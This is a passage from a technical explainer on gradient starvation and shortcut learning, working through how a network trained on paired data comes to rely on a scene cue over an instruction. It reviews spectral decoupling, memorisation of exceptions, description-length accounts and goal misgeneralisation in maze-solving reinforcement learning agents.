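The same error trains both routes, and it shrinks once the network gets the training examples right. This is gradient starvation, the third candidate cause. It can make the scene route's early lead last, but it doesn't by itself determine which route the network ends up relying on.

### How the gradient fades

At a margin of *m*, the slope of the two-action cross-entropy loss has the size 1/(1 + e^*m*), which is also the probability *p* that the network still gives to the wrong action. By the chain rule, an example's gradient on any weight *w* is

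∂loss/∂*w* = −*p* × ∂*m*/∂*w*.

| Margin | Probability of the wrong action | Gradient factor, relative to margin 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.6% |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.2% |

The factor *p* is the same for the weights that carry the background and the weights that carry the instruction, because it depends on how well the network does on the example, whichever input it used. At a margin of 7, *p* is about 550 times smaller than at the start, even if the instruction has contributed almost nothing to that margin.

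### A cue three times as strong as the instruction

Take again the fixed-layout block task with a background three times as strong as the instruction. A linear network computes 3*w*_c *c* + *w*_g *g*, where a positive output means "left". In training, the background and the instruction both match the correct action, so every example has the margin *m* = 3*w*_c + *w*_g. If both weights start at zero, training proceeds as follows:

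1. The background's weight grows at the rate 3*p* and the instruction's weight at the rate *p*, so *w*_c is always three times *w*_g.
2. The background adds 3*w*_c to the margin, which is nine times the *w*_g that the instruction adds. One factor of three comes from the larger weight and the other from the larger input.
3. When the total margin is 7, the background accounts for 6.3 of it and the instruction for 0.7.
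4. With a neutral background (*c* = 0), the instruction alone would give the correct action a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.7)), or 67%.
5. In a crossed case the two contributions oppose each other. The difference is 5.6 in favour of the background, so the network gives the cued action a probability of 99.6%.

The imbalance is greater if each input has its own hidden unit. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, derived the growth equation for such a unit under cross-entropy. If *u* is an input's contribution to the margin and *s* its strength, then

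d*u*/d*t* = 2 × *s* × *u* × *p*.

This resembles the squared-error equation for learning time, with *p* as the error term. Let both contributions start at 0.01:

1. The background's contribution grows at the rate 6*u*_c *p* and the instruction's at the rate 2*u*_g *p*.
2. The logarithm of *u*_c therefore grows three times as fast as the logarithm of *u*_g, which gives *u*_c/0.01 = (*u*_g/0.01)³.
3. At a total margin of 7, the instruction has grown by a factor of 8.8 and the background by the cube of that, about 691. Their contributions are 0.09 and 6.91.
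4. The instruction alone would give the correct action a probability of only 52%, barely better than a guess.

| At a total margin of 7 | Linear network | Separate hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Background's contribution | 6.3 | 6.91 |
| Instruction's contribution | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Confidence from the instruction alone | 67% | 52% |
| Confidence in the cued action in a crossed case | 99.6% | 99.9% |
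| Instruction's contribution after equally long training without the cue | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The last row isolates the effect of starvation. Without the background, the same amount of training would have raised the instruction's contribution to about 5 in either network, enough for more than 99% confidence. Training longer with the background hardly helps. In the linear network, raising the instruction's contribution from 0.7 to 1.4 takes about 1,100 times as long as reaching 0.7 did. In the network with separate hidden units, doubling the total margin to 14 raises the instruction's contribution from 0.09 to 0.11.

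But the fading gradient doesn't explain why the network relies more on the background, because the factor *p* multiplies both growth rates and cancels out of their ratio. If the gradient never faded, the linear network would keep the same nine-to-one split, and the network with separate hidden units would favour the background even more. The network can come to rely more on the instruction only if some examples increase the instruction's weights more than the background's, as crossed demonstrations do.

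### Rare features and brightened dogs

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" for a slightly different situation, in which one feature is rarer than another. Every example of a class contains feature 1, and a fraction *q* also contains feature 2. Neither feature appears in the other class, so the presence of either is enough to identify the class. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each unit initially responds to only one class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − ε of belonging to that class.

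They proved that the network's confidence on an example containing only feature 2 is then at most

1 / (1 + e^(−*q* log((1 − ε)/ε))).

If 10% of the examples contain feature 2 and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72%. If only 1% contain it, the limit is 52%. The proof compares how fast the two weights grow. Feature 2's weight grows only on the examples that contain it, where feature 1 has already reduced the error. Feature 1's weight also grows on the others, where the error is larger. If the weights start at suitable values, feature 1's weight therefore stays at least 1/*q* times as large as feature 2's.

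Much of this limit comes from rarity, since a feature present in a tenth of the examples would get about a tenth of the updates anyway. In paired robot data, every demonstration contains both the cue and the instruction, so *q* = 1 and the limit rises to 1 − ε, which is no restriction. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a policy neglects an instruction that is always present. Explaining that requires a difference in strength between the cue and the instruction, as in the block example.

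Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a standard network to tell them apart. It classified 100% of the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the originals, worse than guessing. They concluded that brightness, present in every image, had starved less frequent features such as whiskers. Brightness is also much easier to extract than whiskers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of ease.

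### Features as directions

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They use the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats the outputs as a linear function of the weights:

*ŷ* = Φθ.

Here *ŷ* lists the raw outputs for the training examples, θ lists how far the weights have moved from their starting values, and Φ records how much each weight affects each output. Multiplying each output by its label, +1 or −1, gives the margins. If *Y* is the matrix that does this, the singular value decomposition

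*Y*Φ = *USV*ᵀ

separates the data into features. Each column of *V* is a direction in which the weights can move, and this direction is what the theory calls a feature. The matching entry *s*ⱼ of *S* is the feature's strength, and the matching column of *U* gives the amount of the feature in each example. The network's response to the features is *z* = *SV*ᵀθ.

Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. In symbols, this is d*z*₂*/d(*s*₁²) < 0, where the star marks the value at the optimum. The loss is cross-entropy plus ordinary weight decay, (λ/2)‖θ‖². At the optimum,

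*z** = (1/λ) *S*²*U*ᵀα*,

where α lists the probability of the wrong answer for each example, the same quantity as *p* above. An example's α depends on its whole margin, to which all its features contribute. A strong feature can therefore lower α on an example that also contains a weaker one, and so reduce the response to the weaker feature.

Their Theorem 2 proves this for two features with *s*₁² > *s*₂² and

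*U* = [√(1 − δ²), −δ; δ, √(1 − δ²)],

where the semicolon separates the two rows and δ is a small positive number. Each feature then belongs mainly to one example, or one group of examples, with a slight overlap. The proof first solves the case without overlap, where the features don't interact. It then adds the overlap as a small disturbance and differentiates the result. The derivative d*z*₂*/d(*s*₁²) is negative and proportional to δ, so the effect disappears if the features share no examples. In a small simulation with a larger overlap (δ = 0.6), raising *s*₁ from 2 to 6 also increased the response to feature 1 and reduced the response to feature 2.

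These assumptions are far from the fixed-layout block task, where the background and the instruction match in every example. Multiplying by the labels turns both training cases into the same pair of numbers, (3, 1). The decomposition then has one direction with positive strength, which combines background and instruction in the ratio three to one, and a second with zero strength. In the theory's terms, the background and the instruction are a single feature. If the background matches the action in only 95% of demonstrations, a second feature appears, but its squared strength is about 56 times smaller than the first's.

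The theorem also describes where training with weight decay ends, whereas the calculation for the block task describes how slowly training moves without weight decay. In both cases, the cause is a shared error that one feature can remove on its own, but the theorem doesn't show that a robot policy will run out of gradient after a certain number of steps.

Pezeshki and colleagues also showed the effect without the approximation. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped groups of points. When a slight shift made the groups separable by a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary it had learned before the shift.

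### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's raw outputs:

loss = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−*mᵢ*)) + (λ/2)‖*ŷ*‖².

The derivation shows why this might remove the interaction between features:

1. Labels of ±1 don't change the length of *ŷ*, and neither does the rotation *U*, so ‖*ŷ*‖² = ‖*SV*ᵀθ‖². The penalty on movement in direction *j* is therefore proportional to *s*ⱼ². Ordinary weight decay penalises every direction equally.
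2. For given values of α, the best movement in direction *j* under weight decay is *s*ⱼ(*U*ᵀα)ⱼ/λ. Under the new penalty it is (*U*ᵀα)ⱼ/(λ*s*ⱼ).
3. The network's response multiplies this movement by *s*ⱼ, so the strength cancels and *z* = *U*ᵀα/λ.
4. Converting back to margins gives *mᵢ* = αᵢ/λ. The margin of each example now depends only on its own α.

Because the margin determines α, every example settles at the same margin, where *m* = *p*/λ. With λ = 0.01, that margin is about 3.4, or 97% confidence. The argument applies only to a network that can adjust its output for each example independently.

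Pezeshki and colleagues also explain this informally. Halfway through training, a network can reduce an example's loss either by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the outputs on examples that the network already classifies well, which the penalty discourages.

The penalty doesn't help in the fixed-layout block task. Every training example has the same margin, however it is split between background and instruction, so the penalty lowers both contributions in proportion. The linear network stops at a margin of 3.4, with about 3.0 from the background and 0.3 from the instruction. In a crossed case it still chooses the action cued by the background, with 94% confidence instead of the 99.6% it has without the penalty.

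### Coloured digits and blond hair

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, where a network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They combined two training sets in which the colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time, and tested on data where it matched only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%.

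Colour predicted the training labels better than the digit's shape did, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong and shape could predict only 75% of them. A network trained to maximise accuracy on that data should therefore have used colour. This means the poor result of ordinary training isn't clear evidence of gradient starvation, in which a network neglects a useful feature because another has already made the loss small.

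The second test used CelebA, with about 162,000 training photographs of celebrities. The network had to classify hair as blond or dark, and only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender that the network handles worst, rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. Group DRO, a method that requires gender labels during training, reached 87.78% on the worst group.

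Both results depended on tuning with information that a developer would often lack. For Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test environment, as other researchers had done on this task. The chosen penalty started only after 450 training steps, about when ordinary overfitting began, so they suggest that a developer might find the setting without test data. For CelebA, they used a variant that pulls the outputs towards a target γ instead of zero,

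(λ/2)‖*ŷ* − γ‖²,

with a separate λ and γ for each hair colour. They chose all four values to maximise worst-group performance.

### What later work found about spectral decoupling

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares spectral decoupling with ordinary training on three datasets. Waterbirds contains bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird, and CivilComments contains online comments whose toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs.

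| Dataset | Ordinary training, tuned with group labels | Spectral decoupling, tuned with group labels | Ordinary training, tuned without them | Spectral decoupling, tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8 | 81.4 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 69.9 | 60.7 | 67.8 |

The method helped in every case, even when the researchers had no group labels for tuning. But when they tuned with group labels, the gain on CelebA was 8.6 points, compared with 43 in the original experiment, mainly because ordinary training did much better. The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay.

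Puli and colleagues disagree with the original explanation of why the method works. They built a linear task with 300 inputs. One input always gives the correct label, and a second, the cue, is ten times as strong but gives the correct label only 90% of the time. The other 298 are noise. A linear network trained with cross-entropy classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% when the researchers reversed the cue's correlation with the label. The network used the cue for most examples and the noise inputs to memorise the exceptions. Training for 50,000 epochs, until the loss was around 10⁻⁹, didn't help.

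Spectral decoupling raised the test accuracy to 100%, even though this task lacks the near-separate features that Theorem 2 assumes. Puli and colleagues' alternative explanation is that cross-entropy favours the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A strong cue needs only a small weight, so using the cue plus noise can require smaller weights than using the reliable input. Spectral decoupling pushes all margins towards the same value, which only the reliable input can achieve in this task. They proved this for linear networks with fewer weights than training examples.

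Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, reached a compatible result by studying whitening, which transforms a classifier's inputs so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. This removes the advantage of a strong feature. They proved that for a linear classifier with centred data, the basic form of spectral decoupling is equivalent to whitening the data and then applying ordinary weight decay. In their experiments, whitening the final features of a trained image network raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, but whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a language dataset in which negation words correlate with contradiction.

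Whitening cannot separate two inputs that always agree, because they vary along a single direction. In Waterbirds, about 5% of the training images break the link between bird and background. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney and colleagues used data with no such exceptions. They joined four images, one of them a handwritten digit, into a single picture, and each image predicted the label. Networks relied on the digit whether or not they were trained with spectral decoupling. When only one of the other three images remained informative, networks trained with spectral decoupling were 49.8% to 50.7% accurate, which is close to guessing and no better than networks trained without it. Robot data in which every scene has one task are closer to these pictures than to Waterbirds.

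The penalty was also hard to tune in other experiments. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) reports a gain of 8.5 percentage points over weight decay on images with an artificial dominant feature, but the simple form of the penalty had no effect and the variant with target outputs needed extensive tuning. In *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021), the chosen penalty strength ranged from 10 on CelebA to 0.001 on two other datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, so success on photographs is weak evidence that spectral decoupling would help a robot policy.

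### Does this happen with squared error?

Many robot policies learn continuous movements, and their losses have no probability *p* of a wrong action. With squared error, the difference between the target and the output takes the place of *p*. This difference also shrinks as the network fits the data, but it reaches zero at a finite output, whereas *p* only approaches zero.

In the fixed-layout block task, the linear network stops at the split calculated earlier, with 0.9 from the background and 0.1 from the instruction. With separate hidden units starting at 0.01, the cubic relation between the two contributions still holds because the error factor again cancels out of the ratio, and the network stops at about 0.95 and 0.05. In a crossed case, the output is about 0.9 in the direction the background cues, so the instruction barely affects the movement.

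The hinge loss gives the same final split between background and instruction. Its gradient stays at full size until the margin reaches 1, then drops to zero. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that the hinge loss makes a network confident much faster than cross-entropy does. On perfectly paired data, these simple networks pass through the same combinations of background and instruction under all three losses, but the loss function affects how quickly they move and where they stop.

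Theorem 2, however, doesn't carry over. With squared error, the linearised network's response to each feature follows

d*z*ⱼ/d*t* = *s*ⱼ²(*b*ⱼ − *z*ⱼ),

where *b*ⱼ is the feature's total weight over the examples. No other feature appears in the equation, so making feature 1 stronger has no effect on feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this may be why some classifiers trained with squared error are more robust. It doesn't contradict the result for the block task, because the background and the instruction there belong to one feature in this sense. The networks with separate hidden units also fall outside the linear approximation.

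Some papers use "gradient starvation" more loosely, for problems that don't involve one input making another redundant. In *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), the term describes a loss that curves much more steeply in some directions than in others, so that the steep directions dominate each update. If the loss is exactly quadratic, progress in the shallow directions is slow, but the steep ones don't slow it further. *OMP* (2025), which presents a method for training robot policies, applies the term to small movements, where the gradient is too weak for the network to correct their direction.

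Squared error has an advantage over cross-entropy when the cue sometimes fails, because it penalises outputs that are too large as well as too small. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, a model that relies on the cue gives larger outputs when the cue agrees with the label than when it doesn't. With fewer weights than examples, the only exact fit uses the reliable input alone, so training with squared error would eventually reach it. A large network could still memorise the exceptions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures what the data contribute. If a digit's class and colour have a correlation of *r*, the share of the variance in class that colour doesn't explain is 1 − *r*². This is 0.19 for a background that matches in 95% of demonstrations (*r* = 0.9), as calculated earlier, and zero for perfect pairing.

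In flow matching, which π0 uses, the loss never reaches zero. The network receives a mixture of a demonstrated action and random noise and predicts the direction from the noise to the action, but it cannot determine the noise exactly. Averaged over the noise, though, the gradient depends only on how far the network's prediction is from the best possible one. If the scene determines the goal, the network can learn to make the best possible prediction using the images instead of the instruction. The average gradient on the instruction's weights then vanishes, as it does with ordinary squared error.

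Comparisons between robot policies suggest that the loss doesn't determine which route a policy uses. When Zhang and colleagues tested for the instruction shortcut, π0 went to the requested object's training position in 197 of 200 episodes. π0-FAST, a version that outputs actions as tokens and learns with cross-entropy, did so in 191. SmolVLA uses flow matching, like π0, but followed the scene in 167 of 200. These policies also differ in pretraining and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

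### Not learned, or learned but outweighed?

A policy that ignores the instruction in crossed cases may have learned almost nothing about how to use it, or may have learned to use it too weakly to overcome the cue. In the block task, the network with separate hidden units is close to the first condition, with 52% confidence from the instruction alone, while the linear network is closer to the second, with 67%. The shortcut rate doesn't show this difference because both networks choose the cued action almost every time.

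Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits separates whether a network uses colour from how strongly it does so. They tested trained networks on blank coloured images, with the colours reversed relative to the labels. The ordinary network and the one trained with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. But the ordinary network was completely confident in its answers, and the other was much less so. When the images also contained digits, the ordinary network scored 23.9% and the one with spectral decoupling scored 67.2%. The network with spectral decoupling still used colour, but weakly enough for the digit's shape to outweigh it.

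Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, looked for the neglected feature inside the network. They trained an image classifier on joined digits and photographs like those of Shah and colleagues, and tried to decode the digit and the photograph's class from every layer. The photograph's class was partly decodable in the early layers but much less so in later ones. The network had extracted some information about the photograph without carrying it through to its answer.

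They then trained networks while repeatedly erasing the features that a small auxiliary classifier could easily decode from the early layers. They chose the settings using validation data in which the easy feature was random. On a simpler dataset of coloured zeros and ones, this raised accuracy with randomised colours from 57% to 99.5%. On the pairs of digits and photographs, accuracy with randomised digits rose only from 58% to 62%. Removing the dominant feature was therefore almost enough for the network to recognise a digit's shape, but it still had much more to learn to recognise the photographs.

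Holstege and colleagues cite evidence that retraining only the last layer on balanced data can often correct a classifier, though this sometimes fails. When it works, the earlier layers must already have represented the neglected feature. Such a result would be harder to interpret for a VLA, because its pretrained language model can represent the word "blue" before any robot training. Finding the word in the network's activity therefore doesn't show that robot training taught the policy to act on it.

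Gradient measurements are also ambiguous. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) tracked the gradients reaching two types of input in a network that combined them. It reports that the weaker, visual input's gradient rose briefly and then collapsed as the stronger input reduced their shared error. The gradient persisted when each input also had its own loss. This pattern is consistent with gradient starvation, but a gradient also shrinks after a network has learned from an input.

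A test like Chen and colleagues', which changes a robot policy's instruction while keeping the scene fixed, can reveal that the instruction has a weak effect even if the policy still chooses the same task. In the linear block network, changing the instruction to its crossed value lowers the margin for the cued action from 7 to 5.6. With separate hidden units, the margin falls only to about 6.8. To reverse the choice, run-time amplification would have to make the instruction's contribution more than nine times as large in the linear network and about 78 times as large in the other.

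## How many examples that separate scene from goal are enough?

The percentage needed varies by task. In three maze tasks, ordinary training needed the intended goal and the shortcut to differ in about 1% to 10% of cases, and some image classifiers still made many errors at 5%. The threshold also depends on the absolute number of such cases, how easily the network can memorise them, and how long it trains.

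### What a few crossed demonstrations are worth

Let *q* be the fraction of training demonstrations that are crossed. As in the earlier 95% example, the best scene-only policy in the block task has an average loss of

*H*(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

The last column of the table applies to the linear network with a fixed layout, once it has fitted the background as well as the data allow but has learned nothing from the instruction.

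| Crossed demonstrations | Loss of the best scene-only policy (nats) | Share of that loss from crossed cases | Gradient on the instruction's weight, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 71% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.199 | 75% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.056 | 82% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 87% | 0.4% |

At *q* = 1%, the scene-only loss is 8% of the loss from guessing. The network gives the wrong action a probability of 0.01 on each paired demonstration and 0.99 on each crossed one. The paired demonstrations push the background's weight up with a total gradient of 0.99 × 0.01, and the crossed ones push it down with 0.01 × 0.99. These cancel, so the background's weight stops growing. Both groups push the instruction's weight up, but the gradient on that weight is only 4% of its initial value. Half of that gradient comes from the crossed demonstrations, which are 1% of the data.

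If each background always appears with the same instruction, learning slows for both together and their ratio never improves. A few demonstrations that break this pairing allow the imbalance to be corrected slowly, at least in a linear network with a fixed layout.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar sequence in image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, where each of the ten digits usually appeared in its own colour. The loss on images with the usual colour quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only once the first loss was near zero. With 1% exceptions, the network named the digit correctly in 50.3% of test images with balanced colours, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. The same 1% was enough when the misleading cue was harder to learn than the answer. When the task was to name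 the colour and the digit was the misleading cue, accuracy was 99.97%.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives how learning speed changes in a simplified model. Learning always slows on examples that fit the cue. On examples that don't fit the cue, learning speeds up if the cue contributes more than the reliable feature. Otherwise it slows, but less than on comparable examples that fit the cue.

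### Memorising the exceptions

The loss on the crossed demonstrations can fall without the network learning to use the goal input. Each recording has its own details, such as a reflection on the table or the exact starting position of the arm. A large network can use these details to recognise the few crossed demonstrations and memorise their actions.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolated this effect in a small classification task. One input always indicated the class, and a cue five times as strong matched the class in 90% of examples. With only these two inputs, the network learned the cue first, then shifted to the reliable input and correctly classified new exceptions, meaning examples where the cue didn't match the class. When the researchers added random inputs that differed from example to example, the network used them to memorise the exceptions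 in the training set. The training loss reached zero, but the network failed on new exceptions.

They also prove a version of this result for linear models. As stated, it covers any match rate above 50.1%, which would make the fraction of exceptions almost irrelevant. But a linear model can't memorise many more exceptions than it has random inputs, so memorising should still fail when there are enough exceptions.

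Bayat and colleagues looked for memorisation in a real dataset, Waterbirds, by estimating how much a network's confidence in a training example depended on having trained on it. The dependence was greater for birds on unusual backgrounds. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) also links fitting such minority examples to memorisation, and traces it to particular neurons.

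The fixed-layout block task shows when memorising pays. Give each demonstration a private pattern of squared length σ² that doesn't overlap with the others. As in Puli and colleagues' explanation, assume that long training leads to the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

1. The goal route needs an instruction weight of 1, so the sum of its squared weights is 1.
2. The scene route needs a background weight of only 1/3, because the background is three times as strong. Its squared weight is 1/9.
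3. The scene route gives each crossed demonstration a margin of −1. The private pattern must add 2, which costs 4/σ² in squared weights.
4. With *k* crossed demonstrations, the scene route is cheaper if 1/9 + 4*k*/σ² < 1, or *k* < 2σ²/9.

If σ² is 100, memorising 22 exceptions takes smaller weights than the goal route, but memorising 23 takes larger ones. The smallest-weight solution mixes the two routes, but the same threshold determines which action it chooses in a new crossed case. As long as there are too many paired demonstrations to memorise, their number doesn't appear in the formula, so the absolute number of exceptions matters here rather than their fraction.

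Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, make a similar argument but reach a different threshold because their reliable feature is noisy. A model that uses this feature has to memorise a constant share of all the examples, while a model that uses the cue has to memorise only the exceptions. Which model memorises less therefore depends on the fraction of examples that are exceptions. This would apply to a robot if some of its instructions were wrong or too vague to identify the task.

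*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion about memorising in general. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data. Memorising becomes less efficient with nearly every new example, while a general rule stays equally efficient however many examples it covers. Above some critical dataset size, the general rule is more efficient.

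### The compression account

Marty and colleagues make this trade-off measurable. Their theory treats a trained network as a way to compress the training labels. The total description has two parts, a description of the model and the corrections needed to recover the labels from its predictions:

total length = *L*(*p*) + Σ −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*).

Here *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model *p*, and the sum runs over the training examples. The length of the model's description doesn't depend on the number of examples *N*, but the total length of the corrections grows in proportion to *N*. A simple but unreliable model therefore gives the shortest total when *N* is small, and a more complex, more accurate one does when *N* is large.

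In the block task, encoding each demonstration takes *H*(*q*) more bits with the scene route than with the goal route (*H*(*q*) is now measured in bits). If the goal route itself takes Δ*L* more bits to describe than the scene route, it gives the shorter total description once the number of demonstrations *N* exceeds Δ*L*/*H*(*q*). The table assumes that Δ*L* is 100 bits.

| Crossed fraction | Extra bits per demonstration on the scene route | Demonstrations needed | Crossed demonstrations among them |
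|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | about 210 | 21 |
| 5% | 0.286 | about 350 | 17 |
| 1% | 0.081 | about 1,240 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 8,770 | 9 |

When the fraction of crossed demonstrations falls by a factor of 100, the dataset has to be about 40 times as large, but it needs fewer than half as many crossed demonstrations. In this account, memorising the exceptions doesn't save bits for a network that infers the goal from the scene, because listing which demonstrations are exceptions takes about as many bits as the corrections do.

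To estimate *L*(*p*), Marty and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger datasets in which only one feature was informative, then added up how much worse the earlier networks' predictions were than the final network's. As in description-length probing, a feature that takes few examples to learn has a short description. They measured *L*(*p*) for each feature before the features competed.

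They tested it on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to tell whether a digit was at least 5. In one test, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer and its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large, and they switched at close to the predicted training set size. Across all their configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt change. The networks were also small and fully connected, and a quarter of the examples in this test were crossed, far more than in most of the cases considered here.

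In another test, more data eventually did harm. The digit gave the right answer only 85% of the time, and a column of pixels carried one of 100 patterns that revealed what the colour meant in that image. Networks used the digit when trained on a medium amount of data, but with more data they learned the patterns and stopped using the digit. More data favours the best predictor in the training set, whether or not it's the intended one. A network wouldn't drop an always-correct instruction for this reason, but it could ignore one that is often wrong and rely on memorised details of individual scenes instead.

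Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can shorten the description of a complex solution, because the network has already learned part of it. A VLA that can already interpret its instructions might therefore need fewer crossed demonstrations than a network trained from scratch.

### When the scene only narrows the choice

Real scenes often go with a few tasks instead of one. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) studied an equivalent arrangement by combining handwritten digits with photographs. In training, the digit 1 appeared with automobiles and cats, and the digit 2 with dogs and trucks. The network had to name the object in the photograph, so the digit ruled out half of the answers but didn't determine which of the remaining two was right.

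In the test images, every digit (the simple feature) appeared with every kind of photograph (the complex feature). When the digit was 1, the network answered "automobile" or "cat" 99.73% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. It used the photograph only to choose between the two answers the digit left open, and called 99% of the dogs cats. Overall accuracy was only 49%, but the network told vehicles from animals 97% of the time.

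Retraining the last layer on data from the target distribution raised accuracy to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Du found the same kind of hierarchy with three levels of features, but it was harder to see when the simple feature was a type of image corruption.

A robot policy trained this way might use the instruction only to choose between the two tasks it knows in one kitchen. Given an instruction from another kitchen, it might carry out the most similar local task. Demonstrations that vary the instruction within a scene wouldn't necessarily teach it to follow an instruction when the scene suggests a different task, so counting them all can overstate how many distinguish reading the instruction from inferring the task from the scene.

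### Cheese in the corner

The most systematic measurements of the threshold come from reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so the proxy goal of going to that corner earned almost as much reward as the true goal of finding the cheese.

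They call each maze a level. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible expected return minus the policy's own expected return. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a regret above a chosen amount *C* under the true goal. Moving the cheese away from the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, much as changing the background makes a case crossed.

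Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training accepts any policy within ε of the best average. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, one of the acceptable policies pursues the proxy goal everywhere, because failing on all those levels lowers the average return by at most ε. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that training will favour it.

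Their second theorem concerns minimax regret training, which aims to minimise regret on the levels where the policy does worst. An adversary chooses those levels, so a corner-seeking mouse would face mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Any policy within ε of the minimum worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any new mixture of the same levels.

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training recovered the true goal.

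| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach a dish that usually holds it | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mixture. The best method, which edited levels and calculated the highest possible return exactly, succeeded in all three environments even at 0.001%. It showed the policy distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mixture. When regret had to be estimated from experience alone, which was harder, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests.

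These policies have no goal input. The reward defines the goal, which is the same in every maze, so the mouse only has to learn once that cheese matters. A goal-conditioned policy has to read the goal each time, so the percentages don't transfer directly to it.

The reasoning behind the first theorem carries over to imitation learning. If a small average shortfall is acceptable in training, a policy that fails in every crossed case can be acceptable too, provided those cases are rare enough. Imitation may make such a policy less acceptable, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. When 1% of cases are crossed, a corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1% of the maximum return, while the best scene-only policy in the block task misses 8% of the possible improvement in loss. The second theorem needs more adaptation, because an adversary can present a crossed scene to an imitation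 learner, but someone still has to supply the correct action.

Training time matters too. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) used a version of the corner task without inner walls and placed the cheese at random in 60% of episodes. For a long period, the policy still headed for the corner and collected the cheese only if it was on the way. It later learned to go straight to the cheese, but stopping training during that period would have produced a corner-seeking mouse despite thousands of informative episodes.

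Their theory describes an idealised learner that weighs regret against complexity. It switches from a simple policy to a better, more complex one after *n* episodes, where

*n* / log *n* = δλ/δ*G*.

Here δλ is the difference in complexity and δ*G* is the difference in average regret. When distinguishing levels are rarer, δ*G* is smaller and the switch happens later. Elliott and colleagues found that complexity rose sharply whenever regret fell, as predicted, but nobody has yet worked out exactly how the idealised learner relates to gradient descent.

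### Fraction, number and model size

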